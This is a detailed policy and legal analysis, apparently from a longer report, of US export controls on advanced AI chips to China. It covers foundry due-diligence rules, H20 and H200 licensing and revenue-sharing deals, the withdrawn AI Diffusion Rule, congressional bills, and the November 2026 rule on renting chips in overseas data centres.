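- One of 24 approved packaging companies did the packaging and confirmed the transistor count.

BIS made companies with parents based in Macau or a D:5 country ineligible for both lists because the governments there might press them to give foundries false information. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has been authorised only if it has applied for approval, and the status expires 180 days after it applies.

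A foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, so a product with up to about 330 square millimetres of silicon would pass. Each die in the 910C is about 665 square millimetres, which gives an estimate of about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. The rule would therefore have stopped the Sophgo order even if TSMC had believed everything its customer said.

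A smaller AI chip could still pass the transistor count. For example, a die of 330 square millimetres with the performance density of Nvidia's A100 would have a TPP of about 2,000, which is enough to put it in the upper tier of 3A090. It would legally need a licence, but the foundry would again have to rely on what the customer said about its speed.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule best known for its control on rented chips, gave designers in places where advanced chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster add that the affected options depend on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company gains nothing by ordering through a European subsidiary.

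TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story based on two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC now also examines customers' major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. Samsung suspended some shipments too. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, though Reuters could not verify how.

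The drawback of the change is that it affects many ordinary products, which rely on the 16- and 14-nanometre processes that chipmakers introduced about a decade ago. Morales (2026) warns in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* that chips for smartphones, televisions and cars are also at risk. In 2025 a foundry could clear a small television chip by estimating how many transistors it had. The same chip may now need a licence if its designer is Chinese, although it has no use in training AI models. Some Chinese designers will probably move to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which can make 14-nanometre chips.

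### Engineers and executives

Since October 2022, BIS has also required US persons to have a licence to support the development or production of chips at Chinese factories that make advanced chips. A "US person" is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under American law, or anyone physically in the United States. Logic chips count as advanced if they use non-planar transistors or a process of 16 nanometres or below.

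"Support" includes shipping an item to the factory, arranging the shipment and servicing equipment there, even if the item is not subject to the EAR. An American engineer could therefore break the law by repairing a wholly Japanese machine in Wuhan. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate such activities only for certain purposes, above all to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. BIS justified the rule by arguing that advanced chips help to design those weapons.

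Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. These executives had to give up part of their work, leave their jobs or renounce their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, appeared in the company's 2024 annual report as a Chinese national.

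BIS relaxed the rule a year later for individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. An American at ASML may again service a Dutch machine where Dutch law permits it, but an American employed by SMIC may not. The rule now mostly affects people whom Chinese companies employ directly. It deprived those companies of experienced managers, but the managers who chose to stay, like Yin, kept their knowledge in companies that American law can no longer reach through the managers' citizenship.

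The rules on deemed exports limit what foreign staff may see inside the United States. BIS determines nationality by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Green card holders and refugees are exempt. If ASML shows controlled American technology to a Chinese employee in the Netherlands, BIS calls this a "deemed re-export".

BIS has applied the deemed-export rule cautiously to AI chips. Its October 2022 licence requirement for chip technology left out deemed exports, so it did not require a new licence for a Chinese engineer at an American chip designer. When BIS controlled the know-how for gate-all-around transistors in September 2024, it let companies keep the foreign staff who already worked with that know-how. Chinese-born engineers are a large part of the American chip industry's workforce, and a strict rule could have sent many of them home, taking their knowledge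 with them.

### Objections to the reach of American law

A state's authority under international law normally rests on its territory or its nationals. The foreign direct product rule goes beyond both, since it applies to TSMC, a Taiwanese company working in Taiwan. The United States claimed a similar authority in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop foreign companies from using American technology to equip a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that no known rule of international law gave a state authority over people abroad based on the origin of their goods or technology. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in The Hague to deliver its equipment despite the US restrictions. Reagan withdrew the measures that November.

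American officials defend the law's reach abroad by arguing that a foundry which buys American machines accepts the conditions attached to them, and that a state may act against serious threats to its security from abroad. When China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that the organisation should not judge matters of national security. The argument about conditions is stronger for machines that TSMC bought after 2020, when it knew the rule, than for those it already owned.

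Companies object more to the burden. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the October 2022 rule, and that others would refuse lawful business to be safe. Another estimated that tens of millions of products were affected. BIS denied that the rule was that hard to follow, but it simplified the calculations and added warning signs to help exporters recognise a direct product. It also said it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. TSMC's decision to halt whole categories of Chinese orders in November 2026 suggests that the worry about excessive caution was reasonable, though the new rule required much of that caution.

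Washington has preferred to bargain with allies. The December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that had their own controls or were likely to adopt them, but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS took a harsher tone in the November 2026 rule, warning that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American system.

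China has started to copy the method. In October 2025 it announced rare-earth restrictions, which it then suspended. They would have covered foreign-made goods if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, as well as some goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The American government can hardly object to this in principle, because it relies on the foreign direct product rule.

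American authority is strongest over companies with something to lose in the United States. TSMC needs American customers, and it also needs American machines and spare parts, which BIS could cut off by putting it on the Entity List. Huawei and SMIC are already on the list, so BIS has less leverage over them. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American law, because Huawei probably had them made with American technology and without a licence. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A data centre in a third country could therefore break American law by using its Ascend chips and Chinese law by switching them off to comply.

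## Licence terms and the bargaining over them

For most of the time since October 2022, BIS has refused nearly all applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. President Trump has eased the terms twice, for Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and for the more powerful H200 in 2026, both times during trade negotiations with Beijing. The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying, so deliveries depended on both governments.

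### Who reviews an application

An exporter applies to BIS online. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to check the application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, a committee discusses the case and its chair, a Commerce official, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior board, which votes by majority, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. Unlike governments in COCOM, no department has a veto. The process is meant to take no more than 90 days.

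The regulations set a review policy for each kind of item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to show why its sale should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh the buyer, the use and the quantity. Many companies don't apply when they expect a refusal, so BIS expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved the H200 to case-by-case review.

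Neither policy guarantees a result, and BIS can move a product from one to the other without publishing a draft. The 2018 Act makes individual applications confidential, so the public mostly relies on companies or anonymous officials to learn who has a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. BIS wanted to keep the largest chip clusters in places with a low risk of diversion, while still letting trusted buyers elsewhere get large numbers of chips. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where they needed no licence.

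The rule divided the world into three groups, usually called tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the UK | Few restrictions for companies based there |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Caps on computing power, with larger allowances for approved operators |
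| 3 | D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP). A buyer in a tier 2 country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, without an individual licence. Larger orders counted towards a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

A data-centre company that met security and reporting requirements could become a "validated end user" and get around the national allocation. A company based in a tier 2 country could apply for one country at a time, and its limit there would rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 by the end of 2027. A company based in a tier 1 country could apply once for sites around the world, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in tier 1 countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country.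 American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

A Polish cloud company that wanted 10,000 H100s would have been over the limit for the exemption, so it would have had to use a fifth of Poland's national allocation or qualify as a validated end user. A German competitor could have bought the same chips with little difficulty.

The rule also created 4E091, a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models. Without it, a developer could train a model on American chips in an approved country and then copy the weights anywhere. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. The caps still allowed training on that scale. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

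Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule as overreach that would give foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the limits for tier 2, arguing that countries with no assured supply of American chips would turn to China. The European Commission objected that only ten of the EU's 27 members were in tier 1, although all 27 share a single market. Anthropic, an AI developer, supported the rule and wanted a lower size limit for orders that needed no licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase into small orders.

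On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries given second-tier status. The Trump administration preferred to negotiate large chip sales country by country, beginning that week with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it.

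### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the limits in 3A090, so at first it could sell the chip to China freely. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company this way without changing its published rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. About three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

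In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

Lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court had struck down a harbour charge on exporters under the constitutional ban. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, but they could not have sold the chips otherwise. Nobody challenged the arrangement in court, since the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

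The sums involved were small. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors" for secret access. It sold only about $50 million worth of H20s from August to October 2025, and 15 per cent of that would be $7.5 million.

### The conditions for selling the H200

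In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. BIS put the new licensing policy into its rules on 15 January 2026. To get case-by-case review, BIS requires an exporter to meet all of these conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter also has to report its link speed, the capacity of the memory packaged with it and its peak power use, and explain any change in its specifications since launch.
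- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter reports how many it has shipped to American customers.
- Exports will not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP of that product shipped to China and Macau is no more than half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States, counting from the product's launch.
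- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, no party to the sale is on the Entity List or certain sanctions lists, and no such user will get remote access.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers, and the exporter sends BIS a description of them.
- The exporter lists every intended remote user that is located in, or has a parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
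- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS, or give barred users access to algorithms trained on them.
- The exporter describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must have an American headquarters, no controlling parent based in a D:5 country or Macau, and no financial stake in the sale.

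An application that includes neither these certifications nor a commitment to supply them before export reverts to a presumption of denial. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

The volume limit is looser than it looks. It applies to each product separately, so each additional qualifying model adds to what China can buy. All American sales of the H200 count, going back to when Nvidia began selling it in 2024. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China, even if American customers had since moved on to newer chips. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

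The customer checks are harder to enforce. Officials can verify a chip's speed in an American laboratory, but they rely largely on what the buyer tells the exporter to know who uses a data centre in China.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia therefore can't use the new policy to ship an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, because that would be a re-export or an export from abroad, which still faces a presumption of denial. A sale to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore faces the same presumption. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in Singapore.

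Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 per cent, as a tariff charged when they enter the country for testing. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 under a law on imports that threaten national security, and exempted chips for American data centres. An import duty avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the H20 arrangement, although its main purpose is still to take a share of an export sale.

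### How many H200s reached China

The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. It has not published the list. Some of the reported names are contentious because the rule excludes military users, and the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025. Tencent disputes that label, and the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a company from a licence.

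The buyers also needed permission from Beijing. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The officials wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated on 11 November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the policy changed. That estimate is consistent with Reuters' report that "several" large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

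Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage outside the mainland, in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already left American control when Beijing held them up.

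The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Sales in earlier quarters might explain some of the difference, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

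On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls that day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, had resigned the week before, during a scandal over his relationship with an executive at a customer under investigation for suspected smuggling. The licensing policy has not changed, so Nvidia could apply to sell more.

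### Rare earths and the trade truce

China's strongest bargaining tool is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other products. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop production.

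The two governments agreed on a truce in Geneva in May 2025, but it nearly collapsed. Washington warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and stopped sales of chip-design software to China, while American buyers complained that magnets were still not arriving. After talks in London in June, China promised to speed up its rare-earth licences and the United States allowed the software sales again. In July Washington reversed its position on the H20, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said was part of the agreement on magnets.

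In October 2025 China announced much broader rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and President Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed to a one-year truce. It suspended those controls and the American affiliates rule but left China's April licensing requirement in place. Trump's decision on the H200 came about five weeks later.

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. On 9 November 2026 China extended its waivers for critical minerals to that date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). China also kept a 24 per cent tariff on American goods suspended and a 10 per cent tariff in force. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two sides proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but had not completed the plan by November.

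BIS issued its control on rented chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The timing reflected a divided administration. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) relays a CNN report that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open. The presidents reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

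Allies find it harder to accept BIS's national security justification for the controls when Washington licenses a chip in return for magnets. Using licences in trade talks also gives Beijing a reason to create new restrictions that it can later trade away. However, American factories needed the magnets quickly, and new mines and refineries take years to build. The November rule suggests that Washington considers some controls non-negotiable, even during a truce.

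### Keeping China dependent, or supplying a rival

Huang argued for years that American companies should compete in China. Technopolis News reports that in April 2026 he said conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, they will find it harder to switch to Huawei's, and Huawei will have less revenue to improve its chips. Sales also help pay for Nvidia's own research. Lutnick made this argument more bluntly in July 2025, when he said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark reportedly offended Chinese leaders and contributed to their campaign against the H20.

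Opponents answer that China will replace American chips as soon as it can, whatever Nvidia sells in the meantime. They argue that each sale eases China's shortage of computing power during the years when it matters most, and that Chinese companies use the chips to compete with American AI developers and possibly to help the Chinese armed forces.

Advanced AI chips are in short supply in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slow enough to export legally, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products, which gives Huang's argument some support.

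But Beijing decides how much dependence to accept. It has tried to reserve H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to leave as much of the inference market as possible to domestic suppliers. If that works, China gets the foreign chips it most needs while Huawei keeps the customers that Huang wanted to take from it. That undermines the case for selling the H200 more than the case for selling weaker chips. The quantities are modest so far. Even 200,000 H200s would have about as much 16-bit processing power as 88,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

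### Congress tries to take control

Because BIS can easily change its licensing policy, members of both parties have tried to write limits into law. The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia argued that American customers faced no shortage, and the White House opposed the measure. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December, and it has not become law. The January 2026 rule has similar conditions on American supply, but BIS can remove them at any time.

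The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further. The original House bill would have treated sales of advanced chips to China somewhat like arms sales, giving Congress 30 days to review a licence and block it by joint resolution. This power is weak because the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. A direct ban avoids this problem. The version now attached to the defence bill would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

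Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or soften it, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). Warren objected to Nvidia's influence and asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations with Xi. She and other Senate Democrats pressed Trump again on export controls during Xi's September visit (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

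Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December was the last approval needed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. A ban on Blackwell-class chips would leave the H200 policy in place, and BIS could still approve or refuse H200 sales case by case.

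## The control on renting chips abroad

For nearly eighteen years BIS left the use of computers over a network largely outside its rules. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that an American company could let foreigners run a program on its server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

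Nvidia therefore needed a licence to send an advanced chip to Shanghai, but a company in Shanghai could rent the same chip in Malaysia without one. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap.

### Renting instead of buying

In a typical arrangement, a server maker sells machines with Nvidia chips to a data-centre operator in Southeast Asia, and the operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A Chinese developer leases some or all of the machines and sends its data and code to them over the internet. It trains a model there and downloads the weights, while the chips stay in the data centre.

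The Wall Street Journal described one such deal in November 2025. Aivres, a Californian server maker partly owned by China's Inspur, sold 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, or 2,304 chips in all, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. The intended user was INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell the chips to INF Tech. *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, also reports Chinese companies using more than 2,300 banned Blackwell chips through offshore rental.

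There is a case for not restricting such rentals. An operator can cut off a tenant, but a seller can't recall a chip that is already in Shanghai. The rent also supports data centres that buy American equipment. But a developer keeps its trained model when the lease ends, so cutting off access helps only if it happens before the model is trained.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and it would not have covered an independent Malaysian operator. The AI Diffusion Rule's caps on chip imports would have limited the capacity available for rent in countries like Singapore, but BIS never enforced them.

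When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to let a Chinese customer train a model if they knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental remained legal.

The Commerce Department later drafted and then shelved new rules, including one for Malaysia and Thailand. In August 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, notes that this was unusual because the staff were investigating something legal. She also describes doubts about whether BIS could police cloud contracts, because its powers had developed around the movement of physical goods.

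The Remote Access Security Act is meant to remove those doubts. It would add remote access to the activities BIS can control under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and in August it was pending in the Senate. Stanciuc expected Nvidia and other chip companies to fight any limit on access to overseas data centres even if the Senate passed the bill. It had still not become law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among upcoming legislation.

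### What section 744.24 requires

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS added a new section, 744.24, to the EAR, using its existing powers over shipments of chips and changes in their use. Legally, the licence is for the chip, not the rental contract. Wiley concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely reversed it.

Under the basic requirement, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chip is for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. This applies wherever abroad the data centre is located. The requirement covers chips in 3A090, the computers that contain them and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth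 memory sold separately. BIS reviews applications case by case.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the tenants are. BIS expects chip exporters, foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership and control. Indirect access to the computing power also counts, so an operator can't avoid the requirement by renting to a reseller that it knows serves Chinese companies.

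The 12 million limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explain that sites are linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and another 300 in Batam, Indonesia. Each group is below the limit, but together they have a TPP of about 12.7 million. If the two sites are linked, the operator needs a licence.

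A licence requirement can also arise after delivery. For example, an operator might buy chips for Malaysian customers, lose those customers and offer the capacity to a Chinese company. If the new tenant's share exceeds the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer, and whoever makes it, including the owner or operator, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the servers second-hand.

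BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for a social media user or products for an online shopper, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption is valuable to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommendation systems, but it is hard to police. A tenant can use the same chips to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, and the operator usually can't see the tenant's code.

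Operators that were providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule's publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this threat because these chips are already in place and their use has not changed, so there is no new shipment or transfer to license. But the operators will need new chips and spare parts, and BIS can cut those off. Goods already on their way have a conditional 30-day exemption, and companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

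The rule rarely uses the term "artificial intelligence" because an executive order has federal agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, instead. BIS therefore calls ordinary AI chips "advanced SI semiconductors".

### How many chips the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and 12 million divided by that is about 758. The table gives the equivalent for other chips.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the limit |
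|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200, as used in a GB200 rack | about 40,000 | about 300 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | about 214 |

Nvidia sells its B300s in racks of 72. Each chip has a TPP of 56,000, so a rack has a TPP of about 4 million. Two racks are well within the limit, but three are just over it, at about 12.1 million. The Indosat racks held the older B200 and had a combined TPP of about 92 million, almost eight times the limit.

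The limit is less than half of what a buyer in a second-tier country could have imported each year without an individual licence under the AI Diffusion Rule. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would complete about 10²⁵ operations in a year, a tenth of the amount at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. Within the limit, a Chinese company can fine-tune models, run experiments or serve a modest number of customers, but it can't train a frontier model at one site in a reasonable time.

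TPP also overstates how useful the newest chips are to some tenants. The B300's score comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers, but developers often use 16-bit numbers in training. At 16 bits, 214 B300s are about a third slower than 758 H100s, so a tenant that wants to train at that precision gets more computing power within the limit from the older chips.

### The five countries

The second main part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

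Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that exporters report the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Microsoft can therefore receive chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption applies only to this requirement. If Microsoft planned to rent 1,000 of those H100s to a Chinese company, the exporter would still need a licence under section 744.24.

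This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in some of their fastest-growing markets. BIS may reasonably expect American companies to be easier to supervise, because American courts can reach their executives and assets. But a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers is at a disadvantage because of a risk it did not create.

Malaysia had tried to avoid such treatment. In July 2025, after reports that Washington was preparing a rule for Malaysia and Thailand, the Malaysian government began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips. The permit helps against smuggling, but it does not apply to a chip that stays in Johor and is rented to a customer in Shanghai. Brazil is the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia. TikTok's plan to use a large new data centre in the state of Ceará may have drawn Washington's attention, though any chips for TikTok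 itself would already have needed a licence because its parent, ByteDance, is Chinese.

### A BIS rule written elsewhere

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the Commerce Department was completing the rule and that the rule could help it answer its critics.

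CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia the week before had heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia.

BIS seems to be using the wording to distance itself from the rule, but the wording does not weaken the rule legally. BIS issued the rule under its own authority, and the 2018 Act exempts most of the agency's decisions from the usual kind of court review. The practical problem is that BIS staff now have to interpret a rule that other departments wrote and make licensing decisions under it.

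### The first weeks

Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). The partners then told customers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia went further than the rule required, since it could have kept supplying American-owned data centres there. This suggests that it was not yet sure which orders it could safely ship.

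One executive complained that operators had no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), citing the same Financial Times report. Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026) reports that banks suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance. Nanos and colleagues write that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

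Lenders could stop a data-centre project before BIS decides whether to license it. Operators borrow against the rent they expect, and rent from a tenant that may have to leave in February is poor security for a loan.

Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at issue in 2026 at $11 billion or more, but this figure does not measure the cost of the new rule. It comes from public trade statistics, and much of the trade appears to be AI servers that went on to China itself. The estimate leaves out chips that Malaysian companies bought and rented to Chinese users, so it is a poor guide to the size of the rental market.

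China's immediate loss is smaller than it would be from a ban on buying, because Chinese companies keep any chips they already have at home. But developers that rely on foreign data centres may have to move their work at short notice, and they will all be looking for replacement capacity at once.

### Whether the earlier rentals were lawful

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", citing the headquarters requirement. In the rule, BIS also makes several claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

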